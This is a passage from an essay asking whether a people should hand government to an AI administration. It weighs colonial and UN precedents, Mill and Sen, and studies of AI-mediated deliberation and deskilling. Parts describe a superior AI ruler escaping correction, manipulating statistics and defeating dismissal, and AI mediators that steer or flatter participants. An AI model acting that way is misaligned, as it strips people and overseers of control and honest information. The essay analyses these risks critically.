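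China's control of the customs service was never complete, because the service had grown out of treaties that foreign powers imposed by force. That control weakened after China lost a war with Japan in 1895. The government had to borrow heavily to pay indemnities, and it pledged customs revenue to its foreign lenders. Britain obtained a promise that the next Inspector General would be British. During the revolution of 1911, Hart's successor, Francis Aglen, agreed with foreign representatives that the service would collect the revenue itself and hold it to repay foreign debts. Aglen later wrote that the service rested "in the last resort not on the Government but on the foreign powers".

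The service kept much of its staff and methods, but the people it mainly worked for changed. Horowitz describes it after 1911 as primarily a debt collector for foreign financial interests. The collapse of central government also contributed to this change, and a service with no stable government to report to might have changed this way whatever its officers wanted. China still had some control over the service. The Beijing government fired Aglen in 1927, and two years later the new Nationalist government appointed an Inspector General whom the British Foreign Office had not wanted.

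The service did not train Chinese people to run it. In the 1860s Hart could say that few had the languages or schooling for senior posts. This was no longer true by the 1910s, but Aglen still refused to promote them. The service's work was also simpler than most government work. Clerks calculated the duty on a cargo from a published tariff and could check each other's sums. The service did not have to decide whether China should spend the money on schools or gunboats, whereas Aldmark would have to make such decisions in Benora.

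### International governments after war

The international administrations that followed the wars of the 1990s had broader powers. In Bosnia, the peace agreement of 1995 created a High Representative to oversee its civilian side. Two years later, at a meeting in Bonn, the governments supervising the peace allowed him to impose laws and dismiss officials, including elected ones. Bosnians still elected their own governments, but the High Representative could overrule them, and only foreign governments could remove him.

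Gerald Knaus and Felix Martin, in *Travails of the European Raj* (2003), compared the High Representative's rule in Bosnia to British rule in India. They objected that he could dismiss a president or a mayor with no independent body to hear an appeal, and that he reported to a gathering of foreign ministers whose conclusions his own office usually drafted. His powers had begun as an emergency measure, yet he used them more widely as the danger of renewed war receded. Knaus and Martin wanted him to give them up. In 2004 Paddy Ashdown, then High Representative, dismissed about 60 Bosnian Serb officials in a single day for failing to help catch war crimes suspects.

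Defenders of the powers replied that elected nationalists had blocked changes that ordinary Bosnians badly needed. After the war, number plates showed which part of the country a car came from, which made it dangerous to drive into another group's territory. The High Representative imposed a common plate in 1998, and people began to travel. He also imposed property laws and dismissed officials who obstructed them, which helped some 200,000 households reclaim homes they had fled. Local politicians had little reason to help the owners, who had gone, by evicting the families now living in those homes, who were often their own voters. An outsider served people whom local politicians had failed, much as a distant Parliament once acted against slavery.

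The political scientist Richard Caplan took a position between the two. He accepted that an international administration may need strong powers after a war, but wanted people to have better ways to challenge how it used them. This seems right for the property laws, since an appeals court would not necessarily have stopped them.

Later events did not settle the argument. Ashdown's successor used the powers much less after 2006, and reforms stalled while nationalist politics grew harsher. Defenders concluded that the outsiders had given up control too early. Critics could answer that the institutions had never had enough support in Bosnia, since they began to fail as soon as nobody imposed them.

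In East Timor, the United Nations (UN) held all legislative and executive power from 1999, after militias backed by the Indonesian army had destroyed much of the territory. The UN Secretary-General, not the Timorese, could replace the administrator, Sérgio Vieira de Mello. The mission restored order, held elections and handed power to an independent government in May 2002. It was less good at building that government. Few of its staff spoke a local language, most stayed only briefly, and the mission cost more than ten times as much as the territory's own budget. After Timorese leaders complained that they had little say, Vieira de Mello gave them half the seats in a cabinet. Four years after independence, fighting between the army and the police drove about 150,000 people from their homes, and foreign troops returned.

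Of these cases, Kosovo and East Timor come closest to government of a whole country, but both were small and had just come out of wars, and the UN always meant to leave. An AI administration would not have the UN's trouble with languages and short postings, so the UN's ignorance is poor evidence of how well Aldmark would understand Benora.

The UN governed Kosovo from 1999 through a Special Representative who could make laws and remove officials. The Special Representative was accountable to UN headquarters in New York, and the mission's staff had immunity from local courts. Under UN rule, Kosovo got a new police force and elected institutions, but anti-Serb riots in 2004 took the mission by surprise and killed 19 people.

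In 1999, after Kosovo Albanians destroyed a Roma neighbourhood, the UN housed several hundred of its residents in camps near a lead smelter and its waste heaps. The next year, the UN mission governing Kosovo shut the smelter because of the pollution, but families stayed in the camps for years, and many of their children had dangerous levels of lead in their blood. The mission eventually created a panel to hear human rights complaints against itself. In 2016, the panel found that the UN had violated the families' rights and recommended that it compensate them, but the panel had no power to enforce this. The UN expressed regret and set up a voluntary trust fund for community projects, but did not pay the families compensation.

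## Who decides what counts as better, and who can check it

The panel that judged the UN's conduct in Kosovo had a clear standard, because nobody disputes that children should be free of lead poisoning. Governments often have to act without such a standard. If Aldmark closed Benora's small village schools and spent the money on better schools in the towns, test scores might rise while the villages emptied. Whether Benorans would be better off depends on how much each result matters, and somebody has to decide that. Somebody also has to be able to check whether Aldmark is doing what it promised.

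### Needs that people discover by talking

Sen has two reasons to value democracy besides the incentives that elections and newspapers give rulers. He thinks that taking part in public life is good in itself and that public discussion helps people work out what they value. He calls this role of discussion "constructive" and thinks it extends even to economic needs, which can look like plain facts.

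His reason is that people don't see everything they lack as a need. In the Upanishads, a group of ancient Indian texts, Maitreyee wants immortality, but people don't consider it a need because nobody can supply it. People come to see a hardship as a need when they learn that someone could prevent it, and they often learn this from one another. A Benoran mother who has lost two babies may blame fate until she hears that women in the next district have midwives and rarely lose theirs. A survey taken before such conversations would show little demand for midwives.

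If Sen is right, an outsider cannot simply find out what people want and supply it, because some of their wants depend on conversations they have not had yet. An outsider that ran the schools and the news would also influence those conversations, and so help set the standard by which people later judged it.

Sen's example is the Indian state of Kerala, where the fertility rate had fallen to 1.7 children per woman by the late 1990s. China's was 1.9, although its government punished couples who had too many children. Sen attributes Kerala's low rate mainly to new values, which people formed partly by discussing how large families affected communities and especially young women. Widespread female literacy helped. The example makes it plausible that discussion changes what people want, but it does not show how much of the fall came from discussion, since educated women tend to have fewer children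 for other reasons too, such as better jobs.

Aldmark could also reply that it has promised Benorans freedom of speech, so they could go on debating what they need and Aldmark could act on the result. And some aims hardly need debating. Aldmark could clean the drinking water, for example, without waiting for a public discussion. Sen's point matters most where good things compete, as the village schools and the town schools do.

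Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, ask whether experts or the people affected should choose the values that AI systems follow. If experts could prove which values were correct, they would have a good reason to impose them. But reasonable people disagree about which considerations matter and how much, which leaves what Steingrüber and Baum call a "justificatory gap". Supporters of democracy hope to close it by giving everyone affected a say. For example, engineers can tell Benorans how much land a dam would flood, but not how much an old graveyard in the valley should count.

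Steingrüber and Baum suspect that neither experts nor votes will be enough on their own. People sometimes seem to vote against their own interests. Condorcet's jury theorem implies that a large majority is almost certain to be right if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. But experts could use the same theorem to defend a vote among themselves, and it assumes that the question has a right answer, which is part of what people disagree about.

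### Can AI work out what a people wants?

AI models still make large errors when they predict how particular people will answer a survey. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that a people has no collective will apart from the procedures it uses to express one. If they are right, Aldmark could not discover such a will by predicting survey answers, even with a perfect model.

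One of their examples is easy to apply to Benora. Seven villages have money for one project. Four want a clinic most, then a road, then a school. Two prefer the road, then the school, then the clinic, and one prefers the school, then the road, then the clinic. If the project with the most first places wins, the villages get the clinic. If a first place earns two points and a second place one, the road wins by nine points to eight. Even if Aldmark knew every village's ranking, it would still have to choose how to count them.

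Benora's own parliament faces the same difficulty, but Benorans can see how it counts votes and change the rule. Revel and Pénigaud stress that voters know what happens to a ballot, whereas nobody can yet reliably trace how a language model turns thousands of written opinions into one conclusion. They would let AI summaries of public opinion guide debate but not bind anyone.

A ruler might try to avoid Sen's argument by having AI simulate the public discussion and then serving whatever aims came out of it. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested such a simulation against a real case. In 2017 a panel of South Korean citizens studied the arguments about whether their country should finish building two nuclear reactors, then met for three days. The researchers took the survey records of 498 respondents, chosen to match the panel, and created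 an AI agent from each, with the respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents read short summaries of both sides and debated in groups of six, and the researchers repeated the exercise with six different models.

Among panel members who took a side, support for finishing the reactors rose from 57.0 per cent to 59.3 per cent after they had studied the arguments, and was 59.2 per cent after the three days. Support in the six simulated panels started between 29 and 89 per cent, but all six ended with a majority against. The models gave the real panel's decision correctly when asked directly, so a lack of information about the outcome does not explain their failure to match it. Agents also reached similar final positions when they never received one another's remarks, which suggests that the discussion had little effect on those positions.

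The test put the models at a disadvantage. They had only five facts about each person, they could not question experts as the real panel could, and the researchers switched off their step-by-step reasoning. The panel's figures are also awkward for Sen, because a survey on the first day would have come within about two points of the final result. But those figures leave out people who had not taken a side, and people who switched sides in opposite directions can cancel each other out. Similar panels elsewhere have quite often changed average opinion substantially.

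### Talking to AI and through it

AI has done better in experiments where real people kept doing the thinking. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) had 4,088 Americans chat with one of six AI models. Most of them discussed proposals from four earlier deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens studies an issue and talks it over in small groups. Across 65 proposals, on subjects such as energy and taxes, the conversations tended to move opinion in the same direction as the polls had. A control group that chatted about travel showed no such pattern.

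The polls had brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, but the AI conversations did not. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but did not test this. Each participant also talked to the AI alone, so nobody had to answer another person who disagreed.

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, connects people to one another. Each member of a small group writes an opinion. One model drafts possible joint statements, another predicts how each member would rank them, and the system picks a winner by combining the predicted rankings as in an election. Members then criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it. The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that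 more than 56 per cent preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), by Tessler, Evans and colleagues, some of whom built the system, adds that it left groups less divided.

A mediator's design affects whose opinions count. The Habermas Machine at first weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but after members added their criticisms, it gave minorities more than their share. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) compared how 18 language models summarised public debate, using 3,000 opinions, and found that they consistently under-represented minority views. If Aldmark ran the mediator, it would decide how much a Benoran minority counted, perhaps without realising it.

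Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) went further in *Habermolt* and built a website where AI agents debate on behalf of absent users. Users could correct anything their agent had said, but only 8 of 91 revised an opinion. Some of the others may have been satisfied. But the opinions agents wrote on their own resembled one another more than those written after an interview with the user about the topic. The comparison is rough, because only 33 opinions came from such interviews, but it suggests that agents partly replaced their users' views with the model's usual answer. Low and colleagues leave open whether a debate held by agents can change what their users want. Sen's argument depends on debate changing what people want, which would require them to pay some attention to it.

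People can also be content with a mediator that steers them. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 879 people discuss, in groups of three, how to divide real money between charities. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but they shifted some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants preferred discussions with a facilitator, mainly because they felt more included, although participation did not become more equal. They also trusted the process more in the conditions where the AI influenced the result. The discussions lasted only five minutes, and nothing suggests that anyone intended the steering. Still, Benorans' approval of a consultation run by Aldmark's AI would be weak evidence that it had treated their opinions fairly.

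### Checking a ruler that understands far more

Even if Benorans agreed on what they wanted, they would still need to find out whether Aldmark was providing it. Tony Rost, in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that the usual ways of checking a government assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. A 200-page court judgment is hard to read, but a determined reader can follow it. An AI far beyond human ability might govern better because it reasons in ways that no human can follow, in which case even full access to its reasoning would not help people check it.

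Rost considers a more cautious arrangement than Aldmark's offer. The AI has a limited task and at least tries to do it. Human institutions can suspend or dissolve it, and its mandate lapses unless they renew it. This arrangement still has trouble meeting each of the six requirements that Rost draws from political theory and AI safety research.

| Requirement | Problem when the ruler is far more capable | What might solve it |
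|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: citizens can assess the reasons for decisions | No human can follow the ruler's reasoning | New political theory |
| Non-domination: people can contest and control the ruler's power | The ruler could defeat any attempt to overrule it | New political theory |
| Subsidiarity: decisions stay at the lowest level that can handle them | The ruler does nearly everything better, so there is always a case for giving it more | Firm limits that an independent body enforces |
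| Resilience: government survives the failure of one part | Everything depends on a single system | Several AI systems that check one another |
| Accountability: the ruler must explain itself and can face penalties | Overseers cannot judge its explanations or be sure that penalties will work | Better tools for understanding AI |
| Corrigibility: people can correct the ruler or shut it down | The ruler must accept limits that it could escape | Progress in AI safety |

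Rost regards the first four failures as structural because they come from the gap in ability, not from the limits of current technology. Accountability and corrigibility currently fail too, but technical progress might fix that.

In a human institution, one check can make up for another. A central bank may explain its decisions badly, but its governor still has to answer questions from a legislature that employs economists, and politicians can eventually appoint someone else. Rost expects legitimacy, accountability and non-domination to weaken together under a far more capable ruler, because all three need overseers who can tell whether the ruler is doing well.

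Overseers can lose the ability to check a system's work long before AI surpasses human beings. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep using COMPAS, a program that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime, although its developer kept the method a trade secret. The court required a warning about the program's limitations and did not let judges base a sentence on it alone. Later research found that COMPAS predicted no better than untrained volunteers. Legislators could have dealt with the secrecy by passing a law. Aldmark could keep its methods secret too, and Benorans would have no legislature to stop it.

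Rost's test is strict. A proposal fails if it misses any one of the six requirements, yet Rost admits that existing institutions do not fully meet all six. Someone who cares only about results could also refuse to count legitimacy and non-domination as goals in themselves. But that person would still need to know whether the results are good, and the overseers cannot tell.

### Judging by results

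People often trust experts whose reasoning they cannot follow but whose results they can check. A patient who knows no pharmacology can tell that the fever has gone, and voters who cannot follow a central bank's models can see whether prices are stable. Benorans could count infant deaths and measure how long court cases take. Rost accepts this reply when the difference in ability is moderate, and notes that Joseph Raz's account of authority relies on people being able to judge a ruler's record.

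Rost sees two difficulties when the difference is very large. The ruler changes so much that nobody can say how the country would have fared without it. It also understands the statistics better than its overseers do and can shape them in its own favour. Even if it were honest, it might be the only one able to tell whether complaints fell because there were fewer problems or because fewer people bothered to complain.

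The difficulty with statistics seems overstated for simple results. Recognising a good result usually takes less skill than producing one, and a Benoran midwife can count births and deaths without understanding how Aldmark reduced the deaths. Judging by results works less well when they take decades to appear, as with a school reform, or when people disagree about what to measure.

Other people can also check how well doctors and central banks perform. A patient can ask a second doctor who knows as much as the first, and can have their temperature taken by someone else. A central bank's main task is controlling inflation, which a separate statistical office usually measures. Aldmark, by contrast, would run the hospitals, compile the statistics and govern everything else as well.

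Rival AI systems might give Benorans their second opinion. Rost thinks several systems with different aims could check one another, and notes that weaker supervisors can already partly oversee stronger models. Benorans would need a rival system that Aldmark did not control and the power to act on what it found.

### What the power to dismiss is worth

A simple calculation shows how much that power could add. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that Aldmark would govern well, which would give Benorans 20 units of welfare a year more than their own government does. There is a 20 per cent chance that it would govern badly, which would cost them 40 units a year. If they cannot end the arrangement, its expected value over 30 years is:

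0.8 × (30 × 20) − 0.2 × (30 × 40) = 480 − 240 = 240

If they can dismiss Aldmark after one bad year and go back to their own government, bad rule costs them only 40 units in total:

0.8 × (30 × 20) − 0.2 × 40 = 480 − 8 = 472

The power to dismiss nearly doubles the value of the offer, although Aldmark is no more competent and no more likely to govern well. With that power, Benorans gain on average as long as the chance of good rule is above one in sixteen, or about 6 per cent, rather than two-thirds.

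These figures assume that Benorans recognise bad rule within a year. Each further year of delay lowers the offer's value by 8 units on average, so the value would be 400 if they needed ten years. Dismissing a good ruler by mistake can lower it more. If Benorans had a 5 per cent chance each year of wrongly dismissing a good Aldmark, perhaps because they blamed it for a drought, it would last slightly less than 16 of the 30 years on average. The offer's value would then fall to about 243, almost the same as if they had no power to dismiss.

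Voters do sometimes punish governments for bad luck, so a defender of irremovable rule can fairly object that Benorans might dismiss Aldmark by mistake. But if they saw their mistake, they could invite Aldmark back, whereas under permanent bad rule they would lose 1,200 units and have no way to end it.

The power to dismiss a ruler also has to work in practice. A Roman dictator held full authority in an emergency but had to give it up within six months, and in 458 BC Cincinnatus resigned after sixteen days. Rost points out that this worked while the dictator's advantage over other Romans was limited and they could punish him for staying on. If Aldmark's machines ran the police and the banks, a vote by Benorans to dismiss Aldmark might have no effect.

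A people that can really dismiss its ruler already has an important part of self-government. To use that power, its members have to find out about bad results, argue about whether they justify dismissal, and reach a decision they can enforce. The ruler is then hardly an outsider, because it has to answer to them, much as Robert Hart answered to the Chinese government when he ran its customs service. Someone who cares only about results therefore has a reason to want Benorans to keep this much self-government, even if Aldmark would very probably govern well.

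### If good rule is guaranteed

A philosopher can remove these doubts by stipulating that Aldmark is certain to govern well. Its rule is then worth 600 units over 30 years whether or not Benorans can dismiss it. The power to dismiss it no longer protects them from anything, and is a risk if they might use it by mistake. If only results count, the argument from assurance fails in this case.

The stipulation must include both that Aldmark will govern well and that Benorans know it will. Without that knowledge, accepting the offer would be a gamble for them, even if it turned out well. A real outsider cannot give people this knowledge by making a promise, so the imaginary case is a poor guide to how they should answer a real offer.

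Someone also has to decide what the guarantee means by governing well, and Sen's argument applies to that question even if Aldmark is perfectly trustworthy. One could stipulate that Aldmark will serve whatever aims Benorans form in free discussion, even as those aims change. If their conclusions bound Aldmark, Benorans would be setting policy and Aldmark would carry it out. If Aldmark only had to consider their conclusions, it would still decide which ones to act on. Benorans might still do well by standards they accept, but the arrangement would depend on their continuing to argue seriously about public matters, and they might stop if their conclusions settled nothing.

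## What being ruled well does to the ability to rule oneself

Mill thought that people with no power to decide public matters would stop thinking about them. In chapter 3 of *Considerations*, he rejected the old saying that despotic monarchy would be the best form of government if a good despot could be guaranteed, calling it a "radical and most pernicious misconception". He granted the despot good laws, honest judges, light taxes and able officials in every post. Such a ruler would also have to follow every branch of government in every district within a twenty-four-hour day, which no king could do but Aldmark's AI systems might. Mill granted the despot this ability too, and concluded that the result would be one man of "superhuman mental activity" in charge of a "mentally passive people".

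### How good rule weakens people

Mill argued that most people take the trouble to think about something only if their thinking may have a practical effect. A despot's subjects can at most make suggestions, and only those with an established reputation can hope to be heard. A few scholars will still study politics, officials will learn their trade, and everyone will still have a household or business to run, but the public will know government only as people know a craft they have never practiced.

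Mill also expected the sympathies of a well-ruled people to shrink. "The food of feeling is action", he wrote, and people with nothing to do for their country will stop caring about it. Public duties have the opposite effect. He thought that Englishmen of the lower middle class gained a wider range of ideas from sitting on juries and serving in parish offices, where they had to weigh interests other than their own.

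This instrumental argument works even if the ruler is neither ignorant nor selfish, and a better ruler may do more damage. Mill remarked that a bad despot sometimes leaves people alone once he has his pleasures, while a good one insists on running their affairs better than they know how. If a lazy governor neglects a village well, the villagers have to organise its repair, whereas Aldmark would have mended it overnight.

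The argument applies equally to a native despot and to a Benoran government that left every decision to its own machines. So, like the argument from incentives, it supports democracy more than independence.

Aldmark has promised Benorans freedom of speech, and Mill considered a despot who did the same. He thought free discussion would prevent much of the harm, but people would form opinions about the government, and sooner or later most would oppose something it did. The despot would then have to give way and become a constitutional king, silence them, or live in permanent conflict with them.

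Hong Kong does not fit Mill's argument well. In its last decades under British rule it had a lively press and almost no democracy, yet its people were among the most enterprising in the world. They also stayed interested in public affairs. In 2003, six years after the British left, about half a million of them marched against a proposed security law. Mill's own evidence consisted of loose comparisons, such as Greek cities with Persian provinces, and generalisations about the character of "Orientals" and southern Europeans. His mechanism was plausible, but this evidence gave him little idea of how strong it was.

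### Mill's exception

Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) defended individual freedom but excluded children and what he called backward societies. "Despotism is a legitimate mode of government in dealing with barbarians", he wrote, provided that it aimed at their improvement and achieved it. He thought compulsion had to end once a people could improve through free and equal discussion.

This exception rests on the same principle as Mill's attack on the good despot. He judged a government above all by whether it helped its people take the next step in their development. He thought that people who obeyed nobody had to learn obedience, which a despot could teach, but that once they had learned it they needed practice in deciding for themselves, which a despot would deny them. Two readers could therefore accept everything Mill wrote about character and still disagree about whether Britain should rule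 India, because they disagreed about what Indians needed to learn next.

Many liberals reasoned in the same way. They believed that all human beings have a capacity for self-government, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they also believed that societies pass through stages and that this capacity emerges only at a late one. Together, these beliefs gave them a reason to rule most of the world. The category of barbarian could also include people in England. In 1839 Mill asked whether educated English workers did not themselves fear "the barbarians whom Universal Suffrage would let in", by which he meant other English workers.

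The political theorists Bhikhu Parekh and Uday Mehta are two of Mill's best-known critics. Parekh accuses him of imposing a single vision of the good life and argues that demands for change must come from within a society. Mehta objects that Mill treated Indians' experience as provisional, like a child's, and failed to see that they already had a way of life they were at home in.

Tunick (2006), in *Tolerant Imperialism*, thinks such critics have misread Mill. He takes Mill's "despotism" to mean government without the people's consent, rather than government that could treat them as it pleased. Mill protested when the governor of Jamaica had people wrongfully flogged and executed in 1865. In 1836 he drafted a despatch supporting government funding for teaching in India's classical languages, against officials who wanted to spend the whole education budget on English, but his superiors overruled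 it. Tunick also relies on Mill's statement that no community has a right to force another to be civilised. That statement is weaker support than it looks, because Mill was writing about the Mormons, whom he thought open to persuasion.

Tunick shows that Mill did not want to turn Indians into Englishmen, but this does not answer the argument in Mill's own chapter 3. A ruler who respects every temple and law code but makes all the public decisions still leaves people without practice in making them. Tunick accepts that Mill denied Indians a say for the time being and did not expect them to govern themselves soon.

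### Who decides when a people is ready

Tutelage is rule meant to prepare people for self-government. Chiu and Taylor (2011), in *The Self-Extinguishing Despot*, reconstruct the training Mill had in mind. People first learn obedience and steady work. They then farm their own land at a fixed rent and keep whatever they produce beyond it, which teaches them to plan and save. Next they learn to resist local tyrants and to think about interests wider than their village's, partly by sending representatives to advise the ruler. Finally, these representatives become a parliament.

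A ruler who succeeded in teaching his subjects to govern themselves would put himself out of power, and Chiu and Taylor find no convincing explanation in Mill of why any ruler would do this. A king might give his subjects a say because he needs their help against rival lords. A foreign ruler with its own army has less reason to do so, and one whose machines do the work has even less. Mill relied on the conscience of trained officials. But those officials also judged their subjects' progress, and Mill was hardly neutral himself. He wrote a long historical defence of the East India Company's achievements when it faced abolition, according to Lal's *Organic Conservatism, Administrative Realism, and the Imperialist Ethos* (1998).

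An outside ruler can also cause the failings that it then cites as a reason to stay. Mill wrote that England had misgoverned Ireland for so long that it had lost the chance to prepare the Irish for self-government, and had left them "unfit for freedom, yet resolved to be no longer enslaved".

In 1916 the United States promised the Philippines independence as soon as Filipinos could establish a stable government. Filipinos had elected an assembly since 1907, but Americans would judge whether the government was stable, and in 1921 an official mission reported that the islands were not ready. Congress set a timetable in 1934, and the date depended at least as much on American interests as on anything Filipinos had learned. American farmers who wanted protection from Filipino sugar had lobbied for it, as had unions that wanted to keep out Filipino workers.

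Foreign governments are still making such decisions about Bosnia, three decades after its war. Põder (2026), in *Interregnum in Bosnia and Herzegovina*, notes that Christian Schmidt's resignation as High Representative brought new scrutiny of the office's powers. The European Union's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, and the United States want the office closed, according to Dnevnik.ba's *Europa i Amerika žele zatvaranje OHR-a* (2026). But Katić, in *Diplomatska ofanziva Evrope u BiH uoči izbora visokog predstavnika*, reports that France, Germany and Britain want it to keep its full powers. Klix.ba's *Britanski lord predlaže kako zatvoriti OHR* (2026) describes a proposal by Christopher Geidt, a British lord, for one last High Representative with a single task and a clear deadline. A deadline would at least stop foreign governments from extending their supervision whenever Bosnia disappointed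 them.

Sen argues that a country has to "become fit through democracy", so he thinks nineteenth-century writers were wrong to ask whether a country was fit for it. His example is India, which the British had doubted could govern itself. In 1947 it had an untried government, a violent partition and no clear political alignments, but fifty years later it was still settling most of its political differences through elections and parliament.

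A defender of tutelage could answer that Indians had already had some practice, since they had elected provincial governments in 1937. That is true, but Indians learned from those governments by governing, which is Sen's point, and nationalists had fought hard to get them. India's success does not show that practice always works, since many countries that became independent in the same period soon had military governments.

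In December 1960 the UN General Assembly rejected colonial rulers' claim to decide when a people was ready for independence. Its *Declaration on the Granting of Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples*, usually known as Resolution 1514, states that inadequate political, economic, social or educational preparation "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence" and calls for immediate steps to transfer all powers without conditions. No country voted against it, but nine abstained, including Britain, France and the United States.

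The word "pretext" leaves open whether a country is really unprepared. The Congo had become independent that June with fewer than thirty university graduates, and its army mutinied within a week. But Belgium had governed the Congo for 52 years and was responsible for the shortage of graduates. Under a rule against waiting, a country will sometimes become independent too early. The General Assembly in effect judged that this would do less harm than letting rulers decide when to leave.

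### Does taking part in politics improve citizens?

If Mill and Sen are right, political participation should make people more capable. Researchers have tested this most often for voting, with disappointing results. Loewen, Milner and Hicks (2008) paid 121 Montreal students to complete surveys around a Quebec election, but required half of them to vote as well to get the money. Those who had to vote ended up little or no more informed or engaged than the others. In Brazil, voting is optional at 16 and compulsory at 18. De Leon and Rizzi (2014) compared young people on either side of 18 and found that voting had no effect on their political knowledge or on how much they followed the news. In San Francisco, however, Shineman (2018) found that people she encouraged to vote in a city election also learned more about it.

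More demanding roles may do more to develop people's ability to govern themselves. Gastil and colleagues (2008) matched the records of American jurors with their voting histories. People who had seldom voted did so more often after deliberating on a criminal jury, though not after a civil one. This fits Mill's praise of juries, but the researchers measured how often jurors voted, not whether they gained any skill. In Mumbai, some city council seats are reserved for women at one election and open to everyone at the next. Bhavnani (2009) found that women were about five times as likely to win an open seat if it had been reserved at the previous election. Some of the winners had gained experience of office, and voters and parties had seen that women could do the job.

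The least encouraging result comes from a programme in which outsiders tried to teach participation. Casey, Glennerster and Miguel (2012) studied a project in Sierra Leone that gave villages grants and months of coaching on how to include women and young people in decisions. The villages got better public facilities. But when these villages later made other decisions, women and young people had no more say than in villages outside the project. A follow-up eleven years after the launch, however, found modest improvements in local institutions.

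These results count against the idea that voting every few years educates people, and most citizens of a large democracy do little more than vote. They fit better with the idea that people learn from having responsibility. None of the studies can show what would happen to a country that gave up self-government altogether, because even the Montreal students who did not vote lived in a society with political parties, newspapers and neighbours who voted.

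### What people lose when a machine does the work

There is better evidence that people lose skills, or fail to acquire them, when AI does a task for them. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. Before AI arrived, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28 per cent of examinations. Afterwards, they did so in 22 per cent of the examinations they still performed without AI. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

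Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more of the practice problems than students without one, but then scored 17 per cent lower in an exam without AI. Adults learning a new skill can have the same trouble. Shen and Tamkin (2026), at the AI company Anthropic, had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant were not clearly faster, and they averaged 50 per cent in a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for the others. Among those with the assistant, programmers who asked it for explanations did better than those who just had it write the code.

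These were individual skills with right answers, and political skill is harder to define. It includes persuading opponents, running a meeting and accepting defeat, and people exercise much of it together, which could make it harder to recover. A doctor who has lost a skill can relearn it from colleagues, but if nobody in Benora had run a ministry for forty years, there would be no colleagues to learn from. But most Benorans never knew how to run a ministry, and a restored Benoran government could also use AI, so it might manage without some of the lost skills.

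Even a slow loss would change the terms of Aldmark's offer. Take the earlier welfare scores of 50 for Benora's own governments, 80 for a faithful Aldmark and 10 for a treacherous one. If what Benorans' own government could achieve shrank by 3 per cent a year through disuse, it would be down to 20 after thirty years:

50 × 0.97³⁰ ≈ 20

Aldmark's lead would have doubled from 30 points to 60, although its own performance had not changed. Anyone who asked each decade which ruler would serve Benorans better would find a stronger case for Aldmark each time. The power to dismiss a bad ruler would also be worth less. Leaving a treacherous Aldmark would gain Benorans 40 points at the start. After thirty years, it would gain them only 10 until they relearned how to govern. The 3 per cent figure is invented, and a real loss might be slower or level off.

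### Teaching self-government while ruling

Aldmark could reply that it would teach as well as rule. The Turkish experiment gives this some support. A third group of students, whose chatbot was designed to give hints instead of answers, did far better during practice than students without AI and about as well in the exam. Aldmark could similarly let Benorans run their own districts, explain the likely effects of each choice, and step in only to prevent a disaster.

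The students with hints still had to solve the problems themselves, however, and Benorans would likewise have to make real decisions, including bad ones. A district that chose its own school policy might get worse schools for ten years. Aldmark, whose claim to rule depends on better results, would have a reason to overrule the district, and each time it did, Benorans would learn that their decisions could be overturned. If Aldmark never overruled the districts, it would no longer be governing them.

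Mill thought that a despot who really educated his people would end up with subjects who wanted to govern themselves. He pointed out that the Jesuits had taught the leading French philosophers of the eighteenth century. If Aldmark taught Benorans well, they would eventually ask it to leave, and a sincere teacher would go. The reply can therefore justify rule with an end date that Aldmark cannot move, whereas Aldmark has asked for an indefinite term. Mill accepted something similar to rule with a fixed end when he excused temporary dictators who used their power to remove obstacles to freedom.

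### If people would rather be comfortable

Benorans might understand all this and still prefer good hospitals to committee meetings. Many citizens of democracies pay little attention to politics and live well. Mill's answer is unpersuasive. He thought that most apparent contentment hides envy, and that genuine contentment without any striving was "mere unmanliness and want of spirit". A nurse who spends her evenings with her children and her choir need not accept this. Her work requires judgement and concern for other people, and she could still sing in her choir under Aldmark's rule.

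Even someone who finds politics tedious has reason to worry about losing civic skills, because she may need them. Someone who employs a driver can take lessons if the driver becomes unreliable. A people that has forgotten how to govern has to relearn it together, possibly while its ruler tries to stop them, and those who need the skill may be the grandchildren of those who gave it up. She could therefore want enough involvement in politics to keep the skill alive.

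The more likely Aldmark is to fail, the more practice is worth having for this reason. If Aldmark would never fail, Mill's remaining argument would be that active people live better lives than passive ones. Benorans who disagreed could reasonably choose comfort for themselves. But they would also be choosing for neighbours who wanted to take part in governing, and better hospitals would not give those neighbours that chance.

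## Using an outsider's competence without giving it power

Benorans may be able to have better hospitals and still govern themselves. If Aldmark's AI systems can run a hospital well, they can also advise a Benoran hospital director, train her staff and plan her operating lists while she and her minister stay in charge. Even someone who cares only about results has to explain why Aldmark would need to rule Benora instead of helping it. Whether superior knowledge gives anyone a right to command is a separate moral question.

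Outsiders often provide services to people they don't govern. *External Actors, State Building, and Service Provision* (Krasner and Risse, 2014) mentions the German carmaker Daimler, which in 2000 began a large HIV prevention and treatment programme in South Africa for its workers, their families and nearby communities.

### The last five points

We should therefore compare Aldmark's rule with self-government that has Aldmark's help. On the scale used earlier, Benorans score 50 under their own governments and 80 under a faithful Aldmark. Suppose they would score 75 if their own government used Aldmark's AI. Then 25 of the 30 points gained under Aldmark come from its AI, which Benorans can have without giving up their government, and only the other 5 count in favour of outside rule.

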